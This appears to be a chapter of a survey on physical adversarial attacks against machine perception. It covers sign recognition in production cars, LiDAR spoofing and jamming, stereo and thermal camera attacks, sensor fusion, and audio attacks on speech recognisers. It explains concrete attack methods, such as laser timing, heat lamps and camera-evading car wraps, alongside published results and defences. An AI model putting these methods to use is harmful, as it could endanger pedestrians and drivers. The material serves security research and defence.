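Testing a single car can't show how common the problem is. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four, all from model year 2023 or 2024, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but label the tested cars C1 to C4, because they agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

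C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Wang's group tested each pair against three hiding attacks, published by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. They built each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published ones or better.

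The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, whereas Morgulis and colleagues had counted a blank display as a failed attack.

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

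Both successes were against C2's stop-sign detection. Eykholt's attack worked when built on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, and Zhao's did the reverse. Neither hid the speed-limit sign from C2. Jia's attack, which had the best published transfer rate of the three and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car, fooled none of these cars. An attacker could hardly have predicted this pattern, since the attack with the weakest published transfer rate, 18.9%, worked every time against one car.

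Wang and colleagues can't confirm why C2 was so easy to fool, because the system is closed. They suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide, or may still be using an older model design. Different requirements for different signs could explain why only the stop sign was affected.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four. They also tested each combination only three times, though the earlier tests of commercial cars used a single run.

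### Memory of signs already seen

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds after last detecting it, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

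This makes a hiding attack much harder, because one brief detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store the sign. It makes an appearing attack easier for the same reason. Suppose a car needs t seconds to store a sign, can detect it from distance d and travels at speed v. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) stretches in which the car could store it. If the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability pᵢ, then

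P(real sign stays hidden) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

If an attack works half the time in each of five stretches, a real sign stays hidden on 3% of approaches and a fake one appears on 97%. The earlier papers averaged success over frames or distances, which would have given both attacks a 50% success rate.

To see how much this matters for actual attacks, the researchers printed them, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and ran public detectors on the video. They then applied the formula for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. In the table, "average" is the older measure and "with memory" is the formula's result. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

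| Hiding attack | Combinations that fooled a car | White-box: average | White-box: with memory | Transfer: average | Transfer: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack on a road sign can fail if it is weak over one part of the car's approach. In the white-box test, Eykholt's stickers hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. This supports the 2017 argument by Lu and colleagues that an attack must work for the whole approach, although the camera's movement protects the car only if the car also keeps what it has detected in memory.

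By the formula, a faster car is also more likely to miss the sign. Consider a case where the range is 30 metres, the car needs one second to store a sign, and the attack works 90% of the time in each one-second stretch. At 30 mph, the approach lasts 2.2 seconds and the sign stays hidden on 79% of passes. At 5 mph, the approach lasts 13.4 seconds and the figure drops to 24%. If the formula is right, the rooftop tests were considerably harder for the attacker than normal driving would be.

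The formula probably overstates the effect because it treats the stretches as independent. The pattern and the network stay the same throughout, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next.

Memory for signs cannot be the main reason for every failed attack in the car tests. None of the six attacks on C1 worked, even though it has no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which does have one. The simpler explanation, at least for C1, is that the attacks did not transfer.

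Memory helps an attacker who uses fake signs. Zhao and colleagues also designed an appearing attack, which was weaker than their hiding attack by the older measure. When memory is taken into account, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time in the white-box setting and 64.2% by transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Wang and colleagues calculated these rates from public detectors and did not test fake signs on the four cars.

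The outcome of attacks that change one speed limit into another, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attack has to work close to the sign. Otherwise, the first reading from far away determines the result.

### The patterned Toyota

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who runs a project called noRecognition, worked with the car channel Donut Media to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern. In August 2026 they drove it past a roadside Flock Safety camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read number plates and also identify vehicles by make, model, colour and visible details such as roof racks or damage. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

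According to TechSpot, Swearingen had spent a year on the patterns and run about 31 million tests. His system paints a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object underneath, and adjusts the pattern if it does. He says the patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. The attack on the camera itself was therefore a transfer attack. The wrap is meant to keep the software from registering the car, although the camera still films it. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out at the time that the evidence was a single test whose video nobody had yet released.

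A fuller account in September showed weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes Donut Media's tests, in which the camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only above 75%, so the pattern had to push the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car with its bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

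That leaves open whether the pattern caused the effect. Covering the windows also hides a feature that helps identify a car, so a plain wrap over the same glass might have worked as well. Carscoops doesn't mention a test of one. The published accounts also give no success rate over repeated passes, and no results for other Flock cameras, at night or at motorway speed. The only source for the 75% threshold is Swearingen, who has a product to sell. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* put the money raised for his patterned clothing at more than $130,000 by the end of August.

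Other researchers can't easily settle the matter, because Swearingen keeps his most effective patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them (Fast Company Middle East, 2026).

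## Laser scanners, stereo cameras and thermal cameras

Attackers can fool ordinary cameras with printed signs and patches. Many automated vehicles also carry instruments that measure distance or heat. Attackers can fool these too, though it is often harder to tell whether the sensor or the program that reads it failed.

If the infrared pulse from a LiDAR scanner returns as an echo after a time t, the object that reflected it is at a distance

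r = c·t/2,

where c is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. The scanner repeats this in many directions and produces a point cloud, a list of positions in space with the brightness of the echo from each.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo discards points that lie off the road and sorts the rest into a 512 × 512 grid, viewed from above. For each cell it computes eight values, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network uses these values to estimate the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle. Other software then groups cells with a probability above 0.5, draws a box around each group and tracks the boxes from frame to frame.

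### Sixty false points

The attackers' device has a light sensor, a timer and a laser. To fake a point 5 metres from the scanner, the device must send a pulse that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the scanner fires. A device 10 metres away can't do this by replying to the same pulse, because the round trip takes about 67 nanoseconds. The scanner in this study fires its 16 lasers in a fixed order, one every 2.3 microseconds, so the device can detect one pulse and time its own to match a later one. The delay sets the distance, height and direction of the false point.

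Cao and colleagues could reliably place about 60 points in a strip 8 degrees wide, whereas a real car close ahead can produce up to a thousand. They replayed recorded attacks, moved the points to 100 different directions and tried 100 random arrangements, but Apollo never reported an obstacle.

They then optimised the false points as an attacker would optimise a change to an image. The budget was physical. The search could turn the whole set of points around the scanner, move it nearer or farther and stretch its height, but it couldn't place each point freely. It minimised

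Σ (1 − p·q)·w,

summed over the cells of the grid, where p is the network's probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, q is its confidence in the detection, and w gives more weight to cells near the spot the attacker has chosen. A gradient search alone kept getting stuck and succeeded in 18.9% of cases on average. Starting it from many different positions raised the average to 43.3%, and the rate was about 75% when the attacker had all 60 points.

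One successful attack helps to explain why so few points can be enough. The attackers injected 20 points, and Apollo reported an obstacle made up of 283. The others were genuine reflections from the road. The grid had discarded much of the height information that would have distinguished the road from an object standing on it. So the scanner failed by reporting points where there was only air, and the learned rule failed by classifying those points and a patch of road as a vehicle. A person looking at the 20 points would probably not have seen a vehicle.

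The attack required full knowledge of the network. The researchers also recorded the false points indoors and merged them with Apollo's recordings of drives in Sunnyvale, California, so the study didn't show that anyone could hit a moving car's scanner. In Apollo's simulator, one phantom obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and another kept it stopped at a green light. The simulator has no physics engine, so these results show the software's driving decisions but not how a real car would have moved.

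### A moving car at 110 metres

Later tests reached moving targets, but only at 5 km/h or less and from at most 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues raised these limits to 60 km/h and 110 metres in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025). Their system uses an infrared camera to find the scanner by its laser light, and a motor to keep the attacking lasers pointed at it.

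Their main attack hides objects by flooding the scanner with rapid laser pulses that drown out the genuine echoes, much like radio jamming. In a test on a private road, a car with a scanner on its roof approached a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the scanner manufacturer's detection network missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the car's braking distance, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the network found the pedestrian in 76% to 100% of frames at those distances.

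This failure is hard to attribute to the network, because the flood had to erase about 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool it completely, and no program can recognise an object from data it doesn't receive.

Some newer scanners send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes that have the wrong gap. An attacker who floods the scanner with pulses sometimes matches the gap by chance, but frequent matches require a firing rate that overheats the attacker's laser. In the laboratory, the plain flood removed at most about 20% of the points from two such scanners. A flood that let the laser cool while the scanner was pointing elsewhere removed 96% of the points from one scanner and all of them from the other.

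On the road, this version hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h, but in only 50% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames at that closer distance without any attack, so the 50% does not show that the attack had any effect there.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle while it was driving itself. In one test it hit an inflatable car at low speed, and in another it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These were pure sensor attacks, because the driving software, Autoware, detected objects without a learned classifier, using a hand-written rule that grouped points lying close together.

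The false wall also shows how much the attackers' hardware had improved. In the road tests, they could inject about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres, so they no longer had to find a weakness in the network that would make 60 points enough. But the attack required an older scanner with a fixed firing order. Newer scanners randomize their timing, which blocks this attack but not the flood.

### Mirrors, shaped objects and tape

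An attacker can also use a mirror instead of a laser. The mirror deflects the scanner's pulse, so the scanner either receives no echo or receives one from somewhere else and records it as a point straight ahead. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, present mirrors as a cheap alternative to laser equipment. According to *MirrorDrift* (2026), they used mirrors both to add false points and to remove real objects. This is a sensor attack because the scanner times the light correctly but calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

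Other attackers have used 3D-printed objects, which Yahia and colleagues consider expensive by comparison. Like a sticker on a road sign, such an object attacks the classifier, because the scanner measures it correctly but the detector misclassifies the resulting pattern of points.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift attack, in which someone sticks special tape over a LiDAR or a camera. The tape interferes before any program reads the data, so the failure is again in the sensor. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) notes that the attack needs physical contact, but both sensors can be reached from outside the car. He gives no success rates, and a person inspecting the car could find the tape.

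### Stripes that change an obstacle's distance

A stereo camera measures distance without sending out light. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images. If the lenses are a distance B apart, the focal length is f pixels and the object shifts by d pixels between the images, its distance is

Z = f·B/d.

The hard part is finding which pixel in the right image shows the same point as a given pixel in the left one. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the usual approach as choosing the shift d with the lowest mismatch C(x, d) between pixel x in the left image and pixel x − d in the right. If the object has stripes that repeat every s pixels, then

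C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

for every whole number n, and several shifts fit about equally well.

Suppose f is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 cm apart. A car 7 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 4, 8 and 16 pixels match just as well, and they would put it 21, 10.5 and 5.25 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this ambiguity into a controllable attack. With simple repeating patterns, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to calibration, which aligns the two images. Both steps probably matter because they slightly alter the stripes in each image, which is enough to decide between matches that would otherwise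 tie.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle seem closer than it is. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Simulations suggest that the attack also works at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

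The study also tested two hand-written programs, BM and SGBM, a control that most research on adversarial examples lacks. BM compares small blocks of pixels, and SGBM adds a penalty for abrupt changes in depth. Neither learned anything from examples, yet both failed, as did three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch. The attackers used plain repeating patterns and did not need any network's gradients.

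Both the neural networks and the hand-written programs failed, so a better explanation than training is that the stripes make the matching problem ambiguous, and both have to solve that problem. A weakness that several neural networks share can therefore come from the task or the measurement rather than from learning.

Learning may still affect how large the error is. The 20 and 12 metres come from one camera, and they don't show that networks misjudge distance by as much as hand-written programs do. *DepthVanish* reports a case in which a plain repeated patch 7 metres away had almost no effect, with an estimated distance of 7.1 metres. Its attack instead optimises the intervals in the pattern. A network can in principle use the rest of the scene to rule out a false match, so plain stripes probably won't work equally well on every network or at every size.

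The attack is hard to class as an attack on either the sensor or the classifier. A person looking at the two images would still see a striped car in its proper place, so the lenses recorded nothing false. But BM has no learned rule to exploit. For someone who buys a ZED2 to get finished distance measurements, the whole device is the sensor, and it gives the wrong distance.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that regular patterns such as the stripes of a fence can also cause this failure by accident. Lights can produce false matches too. In *DoubleStar* (2021), depth programs treated two separate bright lights as a single object and reported a nearby obstacle.

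### A heat lamp beside the road

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they can show a pedestrian in complete darkness. Software in the camera compresses the raw image's thousands of intensity levels into 256 shades, a step called equalisation. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked this step with a $20 ceramic heat lamp, made for reptiles, that gives off no visible light.

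Equalisation normally gives more contrast to the intensities where detail would otherwise be lost. In scenes with widely varying temperatures, it can fall back on a straight line:

output = 255·α·(I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min),

where I is the raw intensity of a pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest in the whole image, and α was 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose the raw values run from 6,500 to 7,500 and a pedestrian has a value of 7,300. The pedestrian's shade is then 169. A lamp with a value of 9,500 raises I_max and lowers the pedestrian's shade to 56. The lamp can be anywhere in view, because I_max is the same for every pixel.

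The researchers put the lamp next to a pedestrian and drove towards them at 40 km/h with three cameras. All three detection networks missed the pedestrian every time in images from the FLIR Boson, a camera used in vehicles. Their miss rates were 93% to 100% with the second camera and 43% to 78% with the third.

The Boson result depends partly on how the researchers set up the camera. In the outdoor tests, they chose a setting that triggers the straight-line rule, to imitate a scene with varied temperatures. At a typical setting, 19% of the images in a standard collection of driving scenes would have triggered the rule, so an attacker may have to wait for a suitable scene.

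Another attack makes detectors report pedestrians who aren't there. Thermal cameras drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the software estimates each pixel's error from recent frames and subtracts it. If a hot, person-shaped object stays in view during this calibration and then disappears, the software keeps subtracting heat that is no longer there, which leaves a human-shaped mark in the image until the next calibration. In a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h with such a mark in the image, the detectors reported a false pedestrian at least 92%, 84% and 55% of the time on the three cameras. However, the lamp that made the mark had to be 50 cm from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third, the Boson.

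Light from the lamp can also reflect inside the lens and produce a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. This effect was much less reliable in motion. At 2.5 km/h, one detector reported a pedestrian 76% of the time, and the other two did so 28% and 24% of the time.

In all three attacks, the camera produced a misleading image before the detector ran, so these count as sensor attacks if the sensor includes the camera's own processing. By contrast, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks involving heat, describes an attack in which the camera accurately recorded a $5 board of small, warm bulbs but the classifier failed, lowering the detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%.

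### Combining sensors

A common proposal is to combine several sensors, which is called fusion, on the grounds that an attacker can't easily fool them all. Some systems merge the raw data, some merge the features that a network extracts from each sensor's data, and some detect objects separately from each sensor's data and then merge the lists.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the car settles disagreements. Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors half the time, independently. If the car reacts to any obstacle that either sensor reports, it misses a real obstacle 25% of the time but reacts to a phantom 75% of the time. If both sensors must agree, it misses a real obstacle 75% of the time and reacts to a phantom 25% of the time. Compared with a single sensor, each rule makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

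Sensor fusion stops some attacks. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors. Simple LiDAR spoofing also tends to fail when the camera image shows no object where the false points are.

The frustum attack gets around this by keeping the false laser data consistent with the camera image. A camera shows the direction of a car much better than its distance, so the attacker places false laser points along the line of sight to a real car, but nearer or farther away. The camera image shows a car in that direction, and the system accepts the false distance. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six types of perception system, including three kinds of camera-LiDAR fusion.

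An object can also mislead several sensors directly. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a study in which two small objects of the same type hid a vehicle from another vehicle's LiDAR, camera and radar. The sensors therefore can't be assumed to fail independently, since one action by the attacker affects all three.

A second sensor may not help, even if the attack doesn't affect it. In the thermal study, Bhupathiraju and colleagues paired the altered thermal images with unaltered ordinary photographs. The lamp lowered one fusion network's average precision for pedestrians by 0.80, from at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's by 0.31. The ghost images produced false pedestrians in up to 98% of cases with one network and 91% with the other. Fusion did weaken the calibration attack, which succeeded at most about 70% of the time, compared with more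 than 90% for thermal images alone.

The second network tends to favour thermal features, on the assumption that the ordinary camera adds little in poor light. This is sensible when neither sensor is under attack, but an attacker may only have to fool the sensor that the system relies on more. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* warns of the same problem at night. The stereo attack also affected a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

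### Checking whether the scene is possible

Another defence is to check whether the data are physically plausible. A solid vehicle blocks laser pulses, leaving a shadow behind it that returns no echoes. If the scanner detects a vehicle close ahead but still receives echoes from behind it, the detection is probably false.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) first exploited the fact that detectors ignored such shadows. Its attack succeeded about 80% of the time without knowledge of the model. A separate check called CARLO lowered the success rate to 5.5%, and SVF, which gives the network information about the shadows during training, lowered it to 2.3%. These are large improvements, but against an attack the defenders already knew. According to Duke University, the later frustum attack got past CARLO, SVF and another check called ShadowCatcher.

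Attackers can forge shadows too, so a shadow doesn't prove that an object is real. *MirrorDrift* describes an attack called Shadow Hack, in which reflective sheets on the ground remove the road's echoes. The gap looks like a shadow, and detectors report an object that isn't there.

For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose checking how similar the competing matches are. Several almost equally good matches suggest that the pattern repeats, and the program can then discard the doubtful distance instead of choosing one of the matches. Although hand-written programs and neural networks share this weakness, the team made separate changes for each, according to the University of Florida.

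The thermal team removed abnormally hot spots before equalisation, which cut the loss in average precision from 50% to 4%. A ghost reflected in the lens appears directly opposite its source, so the team's software finds very hot regions and darkens the pixels opposite them. This removed every ghost in the tests, but an attacker who knew the rule might place a lamp opposite a real pedestrian to make the software darken the pedestrian.

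## Speech and sound recognition

A program that labels photographs or detects pedestrians chooses from a short list, but a speech recogniser has to produce a whole sentence, with far too many possibilities to list. To make it transcribe a particular false sentence, an attacker has to control many of its small decisions at once.

### From sound to text

A microphone turns sound into a waveform, a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts the waveform into short frames and computes how strong each frame is at different frequencies. The usual method, called MFCC, is a fixed formula that imitates the ear and gives the most weight to the frequencies of speech. A neural network then turns the frames into letters. In many systems this network is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier frames.

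DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, processes 50 frames per second. For each frame, its network gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a "blank". The program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so the row "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many rows produce the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase p is the sum over all of them:

P(p) = Σ y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · yₙ(πₙ),

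where each π is a row that reduces to p, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of its i-th symbol in frame i. The training loss, known as the CTC loss, is −ln P(correct phrase).

Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 40% and the blank 60% in each. The most likely row is two blanks, at 36%, which gives an empty transcript. But the three other rows all reduce to "a", with a total probability of 64%. A greedy decoder, which takes the single most likely row, outputs nothing. A beam search, which adds up the probabilities of the rows for each of several candidate phrases, outputs "a". So an attacker has to fool the decoder as well as the network.

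### Any sentence from any recording

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on speech recognition could only reach sentences that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction for DeepSpeech. With x as the recording and t as the sentence they wanted, they solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ,

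where dB is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of a sound's largest value. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the limit τ and continued until it failed. This was a white-box attack, and the gradients ran back through the frequency formula as well as the network.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports attacks on the speech recognizer DeepSpeech, with ten wrong sentences chosen as targets for each of 100 recordings. Sound added to the recordings made DeepSpeech transcribe the chosen sentence exactly every time. The added sound averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. For 95% of the attacks, the level was between −15 and −45 dB.

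Each extra letter in the target sentence required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a perturbation below −45 dB, whereas turning classical music into a sentence took one of −20 dB on average. Carlini and Wagner think long recordings were easier to attack than short ones partly because the attacker can easily silence the sounds they don't need and keep the rest.

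A second loss, adapted from their attack on images, lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, but it guaranteed success only against the greedy decoder. With a beam-search decoder, the transcription was often close to the target but did not match it exactly.

Carlini and Wagner also found that a single step along the gradient (FGSM) could not make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence, and they took this as a sign that recognisers are less linear than image networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because FGSM rarely produces a chosen label on photographs either, and a single step was enough to cause untargeted errors in speech, as it is in images.

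### What people don't hear

In sound, the equivalent of an invisible change is one that listeners don't notice, and the size of a change alone doesn't reliably predict whether they will. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played listeners recordings made with the 2018 attack, and 66% reported background noise, compared with 19% for unaltered recordings.

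A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to save space. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the resulting hearing thresholds to hide an attack on a recogniser that combined a neural network with an older statistical model. Qin and colleagues hid attacks on Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser from Google, in the same way.

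For every 128-millisecond window of the recording, they calculated a threshold θ(k), the level below which people can't hear an added sound at frequency k. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation there, the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 ).

Suppose the threshold is 40 dB at one frequency and 10 dB at another. A 43 dB perturbation at the first frequency adds 3 to the penalty, while an 8 dB perturbation at the second adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore be strong at frequencies where the speech masks it.

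The search first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, ignoring masking. It then removed the limit on the perturbation's size and minimised the recognition loss plus α times the penalty, raising α while the attack kept working and lowering it when the attack failed.

All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo transcribe the attackers' sentence, whereas it transcribed only 59% of the original sentences without a mistake. Noise was reported by 23% of listeners for the attacked recordings and 19% for clean speech, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when listeners heard both versions and had to choose the more natural one, 66% chose the original, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

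An attacker can also use sound that people cannot hear. *The Faults in our ASRs*, a systematic review by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2021), describes DolphinAttack, which plays commands as ultrasound. The microphone's hardware shifts them into the range of ordinary speech. This is a sensor attack, because the recogniser correctly transcribes a command that the microphone should not have recorded. Filtering out high frequencies in software does not stop it, because the hardware has already shifted the command to lower frequencies.

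### Through a loudspeaker

In a room, a microphone picks up the direct sound and then a series of echoes from the walls. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response r, the recording that a single sharp click would leave. They calculate what the microphone receives by convolving the sound with r, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. In rooms simulated this way, the 2018 attack and Qin and colleagues' masked version both had a success rate of 0%.

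Qin and colleagues therefore optimised the attack over many simulated rooms with expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. In 100 simulated rooms not used in the search, the success rate rose to between 63% and 65%. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly in the same rooms. But every listener heard noise in the attacks. Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. These results come from simulations, and Qin and colleagues say the attacks did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

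Other attacks worked when played over the air. Qin and colleagues report that one succeeded with phrases of two or three words, but that in one case its perturbation was louder than the original recording. The attack in *Imperio* (2019), on a hybrid recogniser like the one Schönherr's group attacked, worked in different rooms and over distances of metres, even when the microphone received only reflected sound. Simulated rooms produced more robust attacks than measurements of real ones, so the attacker didn't need to visit the room first. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, included masking and room echoes in the search from the start instead of adding them to a finished attack.

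Most of these attacks needed the recogniser's parameters. Devil's Whisper, an exception in the 2021 review, worked on commercial devices from 5 to 200 centimetres away after about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours of preparation.

### Why audio attacks seldom transferred

Companies rarely publish the parameters of their voice assistants, so much of the practical threat depends on transfer. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights, then nine more that shared a seed. Using Carlini and Wagner's method, they built 17,243 adversarial recordings with targets such as "open the door". None made another copy produce the target sentence, even among its ten most likely transcriptions. Nearly 240,000 recordings made with PGD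 did no better.

Some attacks did transfer when the target was almost the same as the original. When the attackers aimed for the surrogate model's second-ranked transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" instead of "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of the low-confidence attacks and 40% of the high-confidence ones transferred.

The review attributes this result to tiny random differences in the computations of graphics processors, which make two identical training runs produce different models. That explains why the copies differ, but not why the difference protects them, since attacks still transfer between image networks trained on different data. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because the review counted an attack as a success only if it produced the exact target sentence, while Szegedy and colleagues counted any wrong digit.

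Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues gave a better explanation in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They trained five copies of a very small recogniser on the spoken numbers one to nine, then changed one part at a time and measured how often targeted attacks transferred.

| Change to the recogniser or its task | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
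| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| Learned layers instead of the MFCC formula | 60% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Four spoken numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The first and last changes suggest that the main obstacle is that the output is a sequence. If each number transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four should transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4%. For a sentence of 15 words, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Sound doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because images fed through the same program transferred less well than speech. Targeted attacks do transfer between programs that identify a speaker, which output just one name.

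The researchers needed the small recogniser because no change they made to DeepSpeech raised its transfer rate above zero. Their figures therefore show which parts matter in a toy system, and applying them to large recognisers is an extrapolation.

Attacks on the fixed frequency formula transfer much more easily because many recognisers share it. An attacker can distort a command until people hear only noise, while the computed frequencies hardly change. According to the 2021 review, one such attack took seconds to prepare and worked on 12 systems.

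### Shared pretraining brings transfer back

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks transfer between Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. These models first learn general features from unlabelled recordings, a step called self-supervised pretraining. When the researchers varied the parts of the training, they found that this step was the main cause of the transfer. Newer training methods had thus soon undermined the forecast by Abdullah and Karlekar's group that real recognisers would remain safe from targeted transfer.

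Starting from the same public model has a similar effect. The 2021 review noted that one attack transferred from Kaldi, an open recogniser, to a product of the Chinese company iFlytek, and guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned Kaldi (continued training it on the company's own data). In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by fine-tuning four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They built untargeted attacks using only the public versions, with perturbations no larger than about 4.5% of the speech's average amplitude.

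The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The attack raised it from 16.4% to 92.6% on the fine-tuned models, which it had never queried. Up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. Keeping a fine-tuned model secret therefore gives a company little protection, at least against an attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript.

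### Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, copes unusually well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared it with SpeechBrain, an older recogniser trained on far less data. White noise as loud as the speech raised the word error rate to 89% for SpeechBrain, but only to 52% for a Whisper model of similar size. Under a white-box PGD attack with one hundredth of the speech's amplitude, their error rates were almost equal, at 63% and 62%.

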